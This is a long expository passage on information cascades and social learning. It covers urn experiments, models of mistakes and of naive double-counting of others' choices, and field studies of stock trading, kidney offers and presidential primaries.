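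A cascade ends learning in the urn game but helps it in this model, because everyone knows what people in a cascade are choosing and can treat each result as evidence about the state. As private signals improve, people's long-run success first falls and then rises. It is high when signals are poor, because people learn from one another's results. Better signals disrupt that learning and lower success, but success is high again when signals are so good that people hardly need to learn from others.

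## What if the choosers make mistakes or reason differently from what the observer assumes?

The error-free model of the two-urn game rules out the history A, A, B, so an observer who hears it can't use that model to infer the private signals. People in experiments break runs like this quite often, so the observer needs some explanation of why they do.

One account assumes everyone is perfectly rational but drops the fixed tie rule. *Self-correcting Information Cascades*, by Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues, uses the guesses A, A, A, B as an example. The second and third people might copy the first whenever they are tied, in which case their guesses reveal nothing about their signals. The fourth person, holding a b, is then also tied but says B. The evidence is one a and one b, so the odds are even. But an observer can explain any sequence of guesses this way by choosing who copies when tied,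 so no sequence could count against the account.

If the observer allows for mistakes, the kind of mistake matters. Suppose that 5 percent of the time people announce the opposite of what they intended, whatever ball they drew. Two opening A's then give odds of 3.4 to 1 in favor of A instead of 4 to 1, and a cascade still begins. A third person who says B has therefore made a mistake. That mistake is equally likely in both states, so the odds stay at 3.4 to 1.

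If breaks were slips of this kind, only about 40 percent of the people who broke a run of two A's would have drawn a b. In Anderson and Holt's experiment, 15 of 16 breaks came from people whose draw contradicted the run. Goeree and colleagues ran much longer sequences, in which 84 percent of breaks came from such people. So an observer who dismisses a break as an accident usually loses real evidence about the breaker's signal.

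### Mistakes that depend on their cost

The usual way to model this is the *logit rule*, in which people make a mistake more often when it costs them less. Let π be the probability that a person gives to A after seeing their own ball. If a correct guess pays 1 and a wrong one pays 0, the expected gain from saying A instead of B is 2π − 1. The person says A with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−λ(2π − 1))).

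The parameter λ measures how strongly people respond to the gain. At λ = 0 they choose A or B with equal probability, and as λ increases without limit their error rate approaches zero. Goeree and colleagues estimated a λ of 6.12 from all their data. At that value, someone who thinks A has a probability of 0.9 chooses B less than 1 percent of the time, while someone who thinks the probability is 0.6 chooses B about 23 percent of the time.

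These probabilities replace the ones and zeros in the choice factor. In the full model, called a *quantal response equilibrium*, everyone in line also knows λ and allows for the mistakes of the people before them.

Anderson and Holt estimated error rates from their subjects' guesses and used them to recalculate what a person with the private signal a should believe. The probability of A was 0.84 after the guesses A, A and 0.85 after A, A, A. It was 0.73 after A, A, B. Without mistakes, the first two probabilities would both be 8/9, or 0.89, and the third would be undefined.

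Dividing out the person's own a signal leaves public odds of roughly 2.6 to 1 after two As, 2.8 to 1 after a third A, and 1.35 to 1 if the third choice is B instead. So the third A raises the odds by less than a tenth, while a B roughly halves them, as a visible b signal would. The logit rule with λ = 6.12 gives similar probabilities for the three cases (0.82, 0.84 and 0.71).

Allowing for mistakes also makes the opening guesses weaker evidence. With λ = 6.12, the first person says A about 12 percent of the time after drawing a b, so a guess of A multiplies the odds on A by 1.7 instead of 2. Four A's in a row bring the odds to 3 to 1. Reaching 4 to 1 takes about nine, compared with two if nobody made mistakes.

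### Cascades that correct themselves

Under the logit rule, every choice gives some information about the chooser's signal. After a long run of A's, someone with a b signal has less to lose by saying B than someone with an a signal, so they say B more often. Each further A is therefore weak evidence for A, while a B is stronger evidence for B.

Goeree and colleagues prove that the public belief then converges to the truth. The reasoning resembles the martingale argument for unbounded signals, because logit mistakes keep guesses informative at every public belief short of certainty, as rare, very strong signals do in the error-free model. Choices never settle, however, because people still make occasional mistakes even when the public belief is almost certain.

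To see cascades break and new ones form, Goeree and colleagues needed longer sequences than Anderson and Holt's, which had six people each. They had groups of 20 or 40 students guess in turn, with signals that were right either five or six times in nine. The error-free model predicts that nearly every sequence will fall into a cascade and stay there, but only 25 of 322 did. The rest contained at least one cascade that broke, and the average number of cascades per sequence ranged from 3.0 to 7.5 across the four versions of the experiment.

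When a wrong cascade broke, the next one was on the right urn more than 21 percent of the time, whereas a correct cascade that broke was followed by one on the wrong urn less than 6 percent of the time. This difference is the self-correction in the paper's title. The correction is slow, since nearly four in five of the wrong cascades that broke formed again on the same wrong urn. Wrong cascades were also somewhat shorter than correct ones in all four versions of the experiment.

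Cascades break much less often when signals are more accurate. In one extra session, where signals were right three times in four, 28 of 30 sequences of 20 people had a cascade that never broke. The logit rule predicts the direction of this effect, because a person with a contrary signal then has more to lose by going against the run.

Goeree and colleagues classified their sequences with a simple count. A guess outside a cascade adds or subtracts one, a guess that follows a cascade leaves the count unchanged, and a guess that breaks a cascade cancels one earlier guess. They note that this roughly matches Bayesian updating if people facing a tied count follow their own signal about as often as people who break a cascade hold a signal that contradicts it. In their data these shares were 85 and 84 percent, so the count is a reasonable rule for an observer without a computer.

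### People who give their own signal too much weight

The plain logit rule predicts that people whose evidence is evenly balanced will choose each option half the time, but 85 percent of them followed their own signal. Goeree and colleagues therefore let people in the model count their own ball as α balls when combining it with the public belief. They estimated α at 2.46, λ fell to 4.23, and the model fitted far better. They call the error *base rate neglect*, meaning that people give too little weight to what they knew before the new evidence arrived.

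If people overrated their own ball this much but made no other mistakes, a lead of two A's would no longer start a cascade. The public odds would be 4 to 1 for A, but a person with a b would treat it as evidence of about 5.5 to 1 for B, and say B. This error would harm that person but help everyone later in the line. The cascade would begin at a lead of three and would be right eight times in nine, instead of four in five.

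It also means the observer should treat a run of identical guesses as stronger evidence. With α = 2.46 and λ = 4.23, the third A multiplies the odds by 1.5, compared with 1.18 under the plain logit rule. Four A's give odds of 6.2 to 1, about twice as high as before and higher than the error-free figure of 4 to 1.

Choosing between such models isn't easy, even with laboratory data. A model in which some people guess at random and the others take different numbers of steps of reasoning about one another fits the choices almost exactly as well as the plain logit rule, although it describes quite different people. Another model allows subjects to misjudge how often others make mistakes. On its own, its estimates suggest that subjects expect more mistakes than others make, but the discrepancy nearly disappears once the model also includes base rate neglect. An outside observer is in a worse position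 to choose between models than the experimenters, who could see every ball as well as the guesses.

### When one person in ten ignores the others

An extreme case of overrating one's own signal is to always follow it and ignore everyone else. Peres, Rácz and colleagues (2020), in *How Fragile Are Information Cascades?*, add such people to the urn game and call them revealers. Everyone knows how common revealers are, but not who they are. The other players reason by Bayes' rule and follow their own signal when both urns are equally likely.

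Suppose one person in ten is a revealer. The first two guesses still reveal their balls, and two A's give odds of 4 to 1. From then on, only a revealer with a b will say B. This happens with probability 1/10 × 1/3 = 1/30 if the urn is A, and 1/10 × 2/3 = 2/30 if it is B. The likelihood ratios are therefore

- for a further A: (29/30) / (28/30) = 29/28, or about 1.036
- for a B: (1/30) / (2/30) = 1/2.

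About twenty followers double the odds, as one signal would, and a single dissenter cancels that gain. Suppose twenty people follow the opening A, A, and then one says B. The odds rise from 4 to about 8, then fall back to about 4 after the B. The observer has heard 22 A's and one B, but should be about as confident as after the first two guesses. Counting every guess as a signal would give odds of 2²¹, about two million to one.

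A single dissenter doesn't always end the cascade. If someone chooses B straight after A, A, the odds on A fall to 2 to 1 and people start following their own signals again. If even one more person chooses A before the dissenter, the odds fall only to 2.07 to 1. Someone who then draws a b signal still slightly favours A, so a second dissenter is needed to end the cascade.

Over a long cascade, an observer can tell which urn is in use from the rate of dissent. About 33 people in a thousand will dissent if the cascade is right, and about 67 if it is wrong. Nearly everyone says A in both cases, so an observer who notes only that the majority is large misses this evidence. The odds of A fall whenever more than about 4.8 percent of people dissent.

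Revealers provide this information but are wrong one time in three, so if they always make up a tenth of the line, the error rate can't fall below 3.3 percent. Peres and colleagues therefore ask how their share should shrink over time. If it shrinks too fast, only a finite number of revealers ever appear, and a wrong cascade may last forever. They prove that the best share for person t is proportional to 1/t. For the two-urn balls, their formula gives a share of about 35/t and an error rate that approaches 11.6/t. Roughly the first 35 people should all follow their own signals, and the share should fall to 3.5 percent by the thousandth person.

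With milder overconfidence, a wrong cascade can still last for ever. Peres and colleagues note that this can happen in Bernardo and Welch's model, where overconfident people still give some weight to what others did. Logit mistakes, by contrast, restore learning because they give every signal at least a small chance of changing the guess.

All of this assumes that people know the share of revealers. Suppose an observer believes it is 10 percent when it is really 20 percent. In a correct cascade, 6.7 percent of people will dissent, which is the rate this observer expects in a wrong one. As long as the cascade lasted, more data would make the observer more confident that it was wrong. Peres and colleagues leave open whether a group that is mistaken about the share would still learn the truth.

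### Correcting for copying that did not happen

If everyone is a revealer, each guess reveals a new signal and naive counting is exact. Ten A's then give odds of 1,024 to 1. An observer who uses the cascade calculation gets odds of only 4 to 1 and puts the probability of A at 0.8, when it should be above 0.999. That observer ignores eight informative signals, an error as large as the one naive counting makes in a true cascade.

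Between these extremes, a follower's value rises slowly at first. If a quarter of people follow their own signals, about seven followers are worth one signal, and ten A's give odds of 8.6 to 1. If half do, about three followers are worth one signal, and the odds are 24 to 1.

The models lead to quite different readings of the same short record:

| What the observer assumes | Effect of an A in third place | Effect of a B in third place | Odds of A after AAAA |
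|---|---|---|---|
| No mistakes | × 1 | undefined | 4.0 |
| Random slips, 5 percent of the time | × 1 | × 1 | 3.4 |
| Logit mistakes (λ = 6.12) | × 1.18 | × 0.54 | 3.0 |
| Logit mistakes, own ball counted 2.46 times (λ = 4.23) | × 1.50 | × 0.52 | 6.2 |
| One in ten follows only their own signal | × 1.04 | × 0.50 | 4.3 |
| Everyone follows only their own signal | × 2 | × 0.50 | 16 |

The models differ much more about followers than about dissenters. A B in third place counts as about one contrary signal in every model that allows it, except the model of random slips, which the experiments make hard to believe. An observer who is unsure how people choose can therefore interpret a dissent with some confidence, but a long run of agreement with much less.

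Sometimes the record shows whether people were copying. Ten guesses in a row will all agree with probability 5/9 if people copy as in the standard model, but less than 2 percent of the time if everyone follows their own ball, so unanimity is about 32 times as likely with copying. An observer who starts out thinking the two explanations equally likely, and then hears ten A's, should put the odds of A at only 4.2 to 1. But if B's keep appearing after A has taken a lead of several guesses, people are probably using their own signals, and the observer should count more of the guesses.

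This test works only because the observer knows how accurate the balls are. If signals were right 95 percent of the time, ten people choosing independently would all agree about 60 percent of the time, so unanimity would no longer suggest copying. Outside the laboratory, observers seldom know how accurate people's private information is or how people choose, and they have to estimate both from the same record of choices.

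### Estimating hidden information from field records

A few economists have done this with records of real decisions. They write a complete model of the choosers, find the parameter values that make the observed sequence most probable, and use the fitted model to work out what people probably knew. Economists call this *structural estimation*. It can recover signals that nobody recorded, but the results depend on the model.

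*Estimating a Structural Model of Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (Cipriani and Guarino, 2012) uses the trades in one American stock, Ashland Inc., on 252 trading days in 1995. Cipriani and Guarino knew the order of the trades and could infer from prices which were purchases and which were sales. They also inserted a "no trade" whenever about four minutes passed without a trade, which gave an average of 149 decisions a day.

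Herding is harder to explain in a market than in the urn game, because a series of purchases raises the price, so the good news no longer makes the stock a bargain. In Cipriani and Guarino's model, herding occurs because the dealer who sets the price doesn't know whether there is any news that day. The early buyers may have been trading for unrelated reasons, such as needing to invest spare cash, so the dealer raises the price too little. Informed traders know that there is news, so after enough purchases, a trader whose own signal is mildly bad may still think the stock is worth more than its price and buy it.

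The public record sets the thresholds, as it does for guesses based on signals of varying strength. Here the two thresholds, one for buying and one for selling, determine how probable each day's record is if there was good news, bad news or no news. Cipriani and Guarino then searched for the five parameter values that made the 252 daily records most probable.

Cipriani and Guarino estimated that news occurred on 28 percent of days. On those days, 42 percent of traders were informed, and their signals were wrong 39 percent of the time. On an average news day, 2 percent of informed traders with a bad signal would have bought with the herd, and 4 percent of those with a good signal would have sold with it. The 2014 journal version gives the same two figures. Herding was concentrated on certain days, and the share of herd sellers reached 29 percent on one of them. On average, herding moved the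 price by 4 percent of the stock's expected value.

An earlier model by Easley, Kiefer and O'Hara assumed that informed traders are never wrong, so anyone who sells on a day with good news must be trading for unrelated reasons. When Cipriani and Guarino fitted that model to the same trades, they estimated that 9 percent came from informed traders. Their estimate from their own model is 19 percent, because it allows some of those sales to come from informed traders with wrong signals. The model with imperfect signals clearly fits the data better. But the data can't show that traders reason as the model requires, because Cipriani and Guarino identify herding by assuming that informed traders are rational, know all the parameters and differ only in their signals.

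### Refused kidneys

When a kidney from a dead donor becomes available in the United States, patients are offered it one after another in an order set by national rules. A patient who receives an offer can infer that everyone ahead of them refused the kidney. *The Sound of Silence* (Zhang, 2009) studied 9,384 such offers to 338 patients in part of Texas. Patients accepted 2.9 percent of the offers, and the average kidney went to the 34th patient in line.

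Zhang's first piece of evidence comes from 58 pairs of kidneys, each pair from one donor. On average, one kidney in each pair went to the 30th patient in the queue and the other to the 45th. This gap is weak evidence that early refusals influence later patients, because Zhang sorted each pair by which kidney found a recipient earlier, and chance alone would then produce a gap. The comparison shows that a kidney's medical measurements don't fully predict how far down the queue it goes, but it doesn't show whether patients learn from refusals.

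The main evidence comes from a structural model in which each patient has a private signal about the kidney's quality, such as a doctor's opinion, and accepts the kidney if the signal is good enough. The threshold depends on how well the kidney matches the patient's tissue and on how good future offers are likely to be. A refusal shows that the patient's signal fell below the threshold. Later patients don't know exactly what that threshold was, so they average over its possible values.

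As in the urn game, some refusals reveal much more than others. About 11 percent of patients at the front of the queue have a perfect tissue match, compared with 0.35 percent of all patients, so a refusal by the first patient is quite bad news. The next dozen or so almost always refuse because they can expect to stay near the front and wait for an excellent kidney, so their refusals reveal little. Further back, patients have more reason to accept, and refusals become worse news again. Refusals near the end of the queue reveal less, since patients there refuse partly because of the earlier refusals.

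A rival explanation is that all the patients knew something bad about the kidney that isn't in the data. They would then refuse one after another without learning from each other. Zhang fitted a model of this kind and rejected it, along with one in which patients ignore earlier refusals. However, Zhang acknowledges that the test against shared information depends on the assumed mathematical form of the signals. Zhang's own model also assumes that the patients' signals are independent given the kidney's quality. If one doctor advised several patients in the same queue, several refusals could reflect a single opinion, and even a patient who reasoned as in Zhang's model would count that opinion more than once.

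Zhang then used the fitted model to simulate decisions and compare them with what patients would have chosen if they had known each kidney's true quality. Patients who ignored earlier refusals made the right decision 88.17 percent of the time, compared with 89.10 percent for those who learned from them. When patients could also see the private signals of everyone ahead of them, the figure rose to 97.26 percent. So even patients who interpret refusals correctly learn only a small part of the information behind them, and telling them the reasons for a refusal would help far more.

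### Early and late primaries

American parties choose their presidential candidates through a series of state elections, so later voters know the earlier results. *Momentum and Social Learning in Presidential Primaries* (Knight and Schiff, 2010) uses daily polling data to study the 2004 contest. In its model, a candidate gains support elsewhere by doing better than expected in an early state, since a result that everyone expected provides no new information.

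John Kerry won early states unexpectedly and took support from Howard Dean. Knight and Schiff estimate that early voters had up to five times as much influence on the choice of candidate as late voters. They assume that voters responded to surprising results because they learned about the candidates from them. If support moved for another reason, such as voters wanting to back a winner, the polls could have changed similarly without voters inferring anything about what earlier voters knew.

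Later evidence from the 2016 primaries points the other way. *Knockout blows or the status quo?* used more than 325,000 interviews to follow support for the candidates from day to day. It counted only changes beyond the existing trends as momentum, and found little sign that election results caused such changes. Vanderbilt University's *The momentum myth* (2019), an account of this research by the political scientist Josh Clinton, reports that a different order of states would probably not have changed the nominees. The two studies cover different candidates and use different methods, so both may be right about their own contest. But an observer who applied the 2004 estimate to 2016 would have corrected for copying that mostly didn't take place, and so discounted the late votes far too heavily.

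## What happens when everyone in the sequence counts choices as signals?

Naive counting, which treats every choice as a fresh signal, is the opposite mistake. An outside observer who makes it misleads nobody else. But if the people in the sequence make it too, each of them acts on an inflated belief, and everyone later takes that belief as new evidence and inflates it again.

In the two-urn game, the error changes people's beliefs but not their guesses. Under the standard tie rule, a naive person follows their own ball until one guess leads by two and then follows the lead, as a rational person does. After twenty A's, the naive person thinks the odds in favor of A are about a million to one and the rational person thinks they are 4 to 1, but both guess A. The consequences are easier to see when people announce exact probabilities.

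### How the weights double

Suppose people forecast one at a time and each sees all the earlier forecasts. Let sₖ be person k's signal and fₖ their forecast, both in log-odds, and let the starting odds be even. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so +1 means odds of 2.7 to 1, or a probability of 73 percent.

A rational person adds their own signal to the latest forecast. A naive person adds it to the sum of all the earlier forecasts:

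fₜ = sₜ + f₁ + f₂ + … + fₜ₋₁.

The first two people make no mistake, since f₁ = s₁ and f₂ = s₁ + s₂. The third adds both forecasts to s₃ and gets 2s₁ + s₂ + s₃, which counts the first signal twice. The fourth gets 4s₁ + 2s₂ + s₃ + s₄.

Let Pₜ be the sum of the forecasts before person t. Person t announces Pₜ + sₜ, so the next person faces a sum of

Pₜ₊₁ = Pₜ + (Pₜ + sₜ) = 2Pₜ + sₜ.

Each forecast doubles the weight of every signal already in the sum. Person k's signal enters with a weight of 1, and its weight doubles once for each person between k and t, so person t gives it a weight of 2^(t−1−k), as Eyster and Rabin showed in 2010. For example, the tenth person counts the first signal 256 times and their own signal once.

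Suppose the first signal is +1 and all the later ones are −0.5:

| Person | Own signal | Correct forecast | Naive forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 (73%) | +1 (73%) |
| 2 | −0.5 | +0.5 (62%) | +0.5 (62%) |
| 3 | −0.5 | 0 (50%) | +1 (73%) |
| 4 | −0.5 | −0.5 (38%) | +2 (88%) |
| 5 | −0.5 | −1 (27%) | +4 (98%) |
| 6 | −0.5 | −1.5 (18%) | +8 (99.97%) |

In the long run, the first signal has half of the total weight, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on. If the first signal is +1 and every later signal is −0.9, the naive forecasts therefore still climb towards certainty of A, even though the later signals all favour B.

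### Certain and wrong

Eyster and Rabin studied naive forecasters whose signals can be arbitrarily strong. Rational forecasters would be certain to learn the truth in this setting. Naive forecasters always become confident in one state, but with positive probability it is the wrong one.

The sum of forecasts grows too fast for strong signals to correct their beliefs. Take the signals between 0 and 1 from the earlier worked model, and suppose the state is B but misleading early signals have brought the sum to +3. Signals in state B average −1. If the next three people all draw a signal of −1, the sum still rises to 5, 9 and 17. A person facing a sum of 3 needs a signal below −3 to announce that B is more likely, and has a 9 percent chance of drawing one. A person facing a sum of 9 needs a signal below −9, and the chance is about 1 in 4,000. The required signal soon becomes so rare that there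 is a positive chance nobody ever draws one strong enough.

In Eyster and Rabin's simulation of this model, the tenth naive person gave the true state a probability of 5 percent or less about 11 percent of the time, compared with 0.2 percent for the tenth rational person. Fewer than 1 in 300 naive people in tenth place gave it a probability between 5 and 95 percent, while about 1 in 16 rational people did.

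No Bayesian could make confident mistakes that often in any model with two equally likely states. For every time a Bayesian is at least 95 percent sure of the wrong state, they must be that sure of the right one at least nineteen times, so they can be that sure and wrong at most 1 time in 19, or 5.3 percent. In rational herding models, a group may often be wrong or may be very confident, but it can't often be very confident and wrong at the same time.

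Unlike rational public beliefs, naive ones also move in a direction that an outsider can predict without knowing anything about the state. A naive public belief above one half tends to rise, and one below it tends to fall, because later people will count the same early signals again.

If naive people stay moderately confident for a long time, they are probably wrong. Suppose four of them in turn give A a probability of 90 percent, or odds of 9 to 1. The first had a signal worth 9 to 1 for A, and the second had no useful signal. The third combined two forecasts of 9 to 1, which give 81 to 1 for A, so their own signal must have been worth 9 to 1 for B. The fourth combined three such forecasts, which give 729 to 1 for A, so their signal must have been worth 81 to 1 for B. Together the four signals give odds of 81 to 1 in favour of B. Eyster and Rabin prove that the same thing happens for any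 range of moderate confidence, if the forecasts stay in it long enough.

Watching others never makes rational people worse off on average, but it can hurt naive people. If the penalty is the squared distance between forecast and truth, naive forecasters eventually lose about 1/9 on average, because they are certain and wrong about one time in nine. Someone using only their own signal would lose 1/6, so naive forecasters still gain from watching. If the penalty is the fourth power of the distance, which punishes extreme mistakes relatively more, naive forecasters also lose about 1/9. They would then do better to ignore both others' choices and their own signals and always say 50 percent, which would lose only 1/16.

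The loss is clearest when the same people keep choosing. In Eyster and Rabin's model, three people take turns forecasting forever, and each gets a new signal every turn. All three may become certain of the wrong state, even though any one of them could learn the truth from their own signals. Real imitation isn't always so harmful. *Learning Through Imitation* (Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people with access to the same public data chose the best action more often when they could also see others' actions, although those actions added no information.

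### Which networks mislead naive people?

Naive people can do better when they see fewer of the earlier forecasts. *Rational and Naive Herding* (Eyster and Rabin, 2009), a longer working paper, shows that they make no mistake if each sees only the forecast immediately before theirs. They wrongly take that forecast for one person's private signal, but it contains every earlier signal exactly once, so adding their own signal gives the right answer. If each person sees the last two forecasts, early signals dominate again, and the weight on each signal approaches about 1.6 times the weight on the next.

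Dasaratha and He (2017), in *Network Structure and Naive Sequential Learning*, found that in any network, the weight of an early signal in a later forecast is the number of paths by which it can reach that forecast. If everyone sees everyone before them, person k's signal can reach person t directly or through any selection of the t − 1 − k people in between. This gives it a weight of 2^(t−1−k), as before.

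Naive people learn the truth if and only if each person's share of all the paths into the latest forecast shrinks to zero as the line grows. The proof assumes that signals are unbounded, that their log-odds have finite variance, and that everyone late in the line is linked, at least indirectly, to somebody early. Most common models of social networks don't meet this condition, because the first few people keep a fixed share of the influence no matter how many others join.

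For normally distributed signals, Dasaratha and He can calculate how often naive people end up wrong. Suppose the signal has mean +1 in one state and −1 in the other, with standard deviation σ, and each person gives every earlier forecast a weight of q. A weight of 1/4 works roughly like a one in four chance of seeing each predecessor. The probability of ending up certain of the wrong state is

Φ(−(1/σ) × √(1 + 2/q)),

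where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Someone who saw m of the signals directly would favour the wrong state with probability Φ(−√m/σ). An endless naive line is therefore exactly as likely to pick the right state as one person who has seen 1 + 2/q signals. If everyone sees everyone, that is three signals. If q is 1/4, it is nine.

More links therefore make naive people less accurate in the long run. If each private signal is right 84 percent of the time, the chance of a wrong consensus is 4.2 percent at full link density and 0.13 percent at q = 1/4. Splitting the population into two groups with weaker links between them also makes a wrong consensus less likely, because the groups copy each other less. But if people can see only which option others chose, the two groups may disagree forever, even as people see more and more members of the other group.

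Other theories of double-counting predict less damage. In 2003, DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel proposed a model of *persuasion bias* in which neighbours repeatedly exchange beliefs and each person averages what they hear as if it were new. According to Dasaratha and He, people in such models reach a consensus, which in large networks is correct unless a few members are too influential. Unlike a naive sum, an average can't be more extreme than every belief that goes into it. The theories also treat public information differently. A naive diner in Eyster and Rabin's model who knows that everybody read the same restaurant review doesn't count it again with each new customer, but a person persuaded by repetition alone would.

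Guarino and Jehiel's model of *coarse inference* (2013) assumes that people know how choices are related to the state overall, but not how each choice depends on the chooser's private signal. They also give early signals too much weight, yet they still learn the truth when choices reveal exact beliefs. Overweighting early signals causes lasting error only if those signals' share of the total weight does not shrink toward zero as more people join.

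### Forgetting what an earlier generation knew

With two states, naive people reach the wrong conclusion because the first few signals happen to mislead them. *Naive Social Learning, Mislearning, and Unlearning* (Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin, 2015) shows that with more states, they can do so even when the early evidence is excellent.

Suppose project A pays either 1 or 3 and project B pays either 0 or 2, with all four combinations equally likely. Investors choose between them in large generations, and each generation sees only the choices of the one before. The first generation relies on private signals. Suppose 60 percent of people who do so choose A when it pays 1 more than B, and 80 percent when it pays 3 more.

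If A pays 3 and B pays 2, about 60 percent of the first generation choose A. The second generation correctly infers that A is better by 1, so all of them choose A. The third generation sees that everyone chose A and treats those choices as independent. If 100 investors did decide independently, they would be about three trillion times as likely to all choose A if it were better by 3 as if it were better by 1. The third generation therefore becomes convinced that A pays 3 and B pays nothing, and every later generation believes the same.

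Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin call this *unlearning*. Belief in a state can last only if people who are certain of it behave more like people choosing independently in that state than in any other. They call a state *abandoned* if people always come to disbelieve it, even when it is true. Of the four combinations in the example, the two in which A is better by only 1 are abandoned. The investors still choose the better project, but they would pay far too much to get A instead of B.

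People also choose badly in other cases. Suppose there are many treatments for an illness, none fully effective, and most patients would rather have no treatment than an unproven one. A desperate minority will try anything, and once they know which treatment is least bad, they all choose it. Later patients think it unlikely that so many people would independently pick the same treatment unless it worked, so eventually everyone takes it.

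### Is full naivety too extreme?

Eyster and Rabin mean full naivety to describe a lapse of attention. A naive person in their sense doesn't think about where other people's beliefs came from. The model may therefore be relevant to real groups even though few people believe that everyone ahead of them ignored everyone else. Eyster and Rabin agree that the model is extreme and expect some of its predictions to be wrong.

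Eyster and Rabin's main reply, in the 2013 draft of their later paper, is a theorem that needs only a mild form of the error, redundancy neglect. Suppose that whenever the last N people all raise their log-odds by some amount, the next person raises theirs by at least (1 + c) times that amount, for some fixed c above zero. Suppose also that nobody anti-imitates and that people always give their own signal positive but bounded weight. Under these assumptions, there is a positive probability that everyone becomes certain of the wrong state, however small c is.

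Overrating one's own signal can help later people in the urn game, but it doesn't remove this danger. Neither does reading too little into other people's choices. Even if that stops people from ever being more than 90 percent sure of the truth, they may still become 90 percent sure of something false.

But the probability that the line ends up wrong, though positive, can be very small. Suppose each person multiplies the latest log-odds by 1 + c before adding their own signal. For normal signals, Dasaratha and He's formula applies with c in place of q. If c is 0.1, the line does as well as someone who has seen 21 signals. When individual signals point the right way 84 percent of the time, the line ends up wrong only about twice in a million. When they point the right way only 55 percent of the time, it ends up wrong 28 percent of the time. Mild redundancy neglect is therefore a serious problem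 mainly where each person knows very little.

The theorem also assumes that everyone makes the error, although Eyster and Rabin conjecture that its conclusion holds as long as people make the error on average. In their 2009 paper, they mix naive people with rational people who know exactly who is naive. The rational people learn the truth from the same record that may leave the naive people certain of something false.

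### How small an error is enough?

People may know that others copy but misjudge how many do. In Bohren's 2016 model of this problem, some people see the earlier choices and others see only their own signal. The second group behaves like the revealers in the earlier urn example. If the share of revealers is constant, the urn arithmetic shows how far people can misjudge that share and still learn the truth.

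Suppose people believe that one person in ten is a revealer, so that, as before, a run of A's makes them less confident of A whenever more than 4.8 percent of people dissent. The actual dissent rate is a third of the true share of revealers if the run is right and two-thirds of it if the run is wrong. The long-run result therefore depends on the true share:

| True share of revealers | What happens in the long run |
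|---|---|
| Below 7.2% | A wrong run may last for ever, because too few people dissent |
| 7.2% to 14.5% | Only a correct run can last, so people learn the truth |
| Above 14.5% | No run lasts, because even a correct one draws too much dissent |

People in the first row underestimate how much others copy, and people in the third row overestimate it. Naive counters underestimate it the most, because they treat everyone as a revealer. By the same calculation, they risk a permanent run of wrong choices whenever the true share of revealers is below 75 percent.

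The middle row agrees with a general result in *Learning with Heterogeneous Misspecified Models* (Bohren and Hauser, 2017). With two states, people are certain to learn the truth if their understanding of signals and of one another is close enough to correct. Bohren and Hauser also allow different people to make different mistakes. Someone who interprets their own signals perfectly may then be misled as badly as a biased person, simply because they don't know that others are biased.

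Their result requires choices to remain informative however confident people become, and in the urn example only the revealers ensure this. If people believe that 1 percent of people are revealers, the safe range for the true share is only 0.7 to 1.4 percent. An error of half a percentage point is then enough to prevent learning, though it is harmless when the believed share is 10 percent.

*Misinterpreting Others and the Fragility of Social Learning* (Frick, Iijima and Ishii, 2020) shows that there may be no safe range. In its model, everyone receives one private signal at the start, then repeatedly meets random people and sees what they choose. People's choices depend on their tastes as well as their beliefs, and everyone is slightly wrong about how tastes vary in the population.

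Suppose a product's quality lies between 0 and 1. If everyone were certain that the quality was 0.60, 60 percent would buy it, and likewise for any other value. But people slightly overestimate how easy others are to please, and expect 61 percent to buy at that quality. When they see 60 percent buying, they conclude that the quality is 0.59. Then 59 percent buy, people lower their estimate to 0.58, and so on down to zero. The true quality doesn't affect this decline, because by then people are responding only to one another's purchases. A smaller error would slow the decline, but it would still end at zero.

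Frick and colleagues also find that errors do less harm when the quality has fewer possible values. If it could only be 0, 0.5 or 1, an error of one percentage point would do no harm, since 50 percent buying would still fit a quality of 0.5 far better than either alternative. They suggest that a consumer protection agency might therefore do better to publish vague information than precise information. But when everyone sees the same public record of choices, tiny errors about other people can lead everyone to the same wrong belief even if the quality has finitely many possible values, unless independent information keeps arriving. The two papers disagree about how robust learning is because Bohren and Hauser assume that it does keep arriving.

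Frick and colleagues contrast their result with the case of a single person who learns from repeated signals. That person's long-run belief is nearly right if their misunderstanding is small. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) gives an exception in which two explanations fit the data equally well. An arbitrarily small misunderstanding can then change which one a person settles on, for example whether they blame themselves or their circumstances.

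Small mistakes about who sees whom can be just as harmful. In *Social Learning with Selective Sampling* (2026), people see only some of the earlier choices and are slightly wrong about how those choices reach them. They may take a missing choice as proof that the person chose one particular option. Arbitrarily small errors of this kind can prevent people from learning the truth, even though they would learn it under either the real arrangement or the one they imagine if they understood that arrangement correctly. So no single margin of error is safe for every network of the kind the paper studies, though any particular network may still have a safe margin.

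## Do people in two-option experiments read others' choices correctly?

Naive counting can leave a whole line of people certain of something false, so it matters how common the mistake is. Much of the evidence comes from urn experiments in which subjects can guess only A or B. Subjects often trust others too little, which looks like the opposite mistake, but they also trust long runs of identical guesses too much.

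### The first urn experiment

In Anderson and Holt's 1997 experiment, 72 subjects played the urn game in groups of six and earned $2 for each correct guess. Half of the groups used the standard urns.

A cascade was possible in 56 rounds and formed in 41 of them, so people do follow others' guesses against the evidence of their own ball. But when the earlier guesses outweighed a person's own ball, the person still guessed according to the ball 26 percent of the time.

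This mistake cost less than the error-free model implies. If nobody made errors, a person who heard two guesses of A and drew a b would win two times in three by saying A. With the error rates that Anderson and Holt estimated from their subjects' guesses, saying A wins only about 57 percent of the time, and saying B instead costs about 26 cents on average.

The 41 cascades show that the followers didn't ignore the earlier guesses, but they are poor evidence that the followers read those guesses correctly. In this game, naive counters make the same guesses as Bayesians as long as nobody makes a mistake.

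### Counting balls without weighing them

In the other half of the groups, urn A held six a's and one b, and urn B held five a's and two b's. Drawing an a multiplies the odds of urn A by only 6/5, while drawing a b halves them, so it takes four a's to outweigh one b.

Suppose the first two people say A, so their balls were both a, and the third draws a b. Each a multiplies the odds of A by 1.2 and the b halves them, so the odds of A are 0.72 to 1 and B is the better guess, with a 58 percent chance of being right. Someone who only counts the balls will say A, because there are two a's and one b. Anderson and Holt found 82 cases in which counting and Bayes' rule led to different guesses, and people made the Bayesian guess in half of them.

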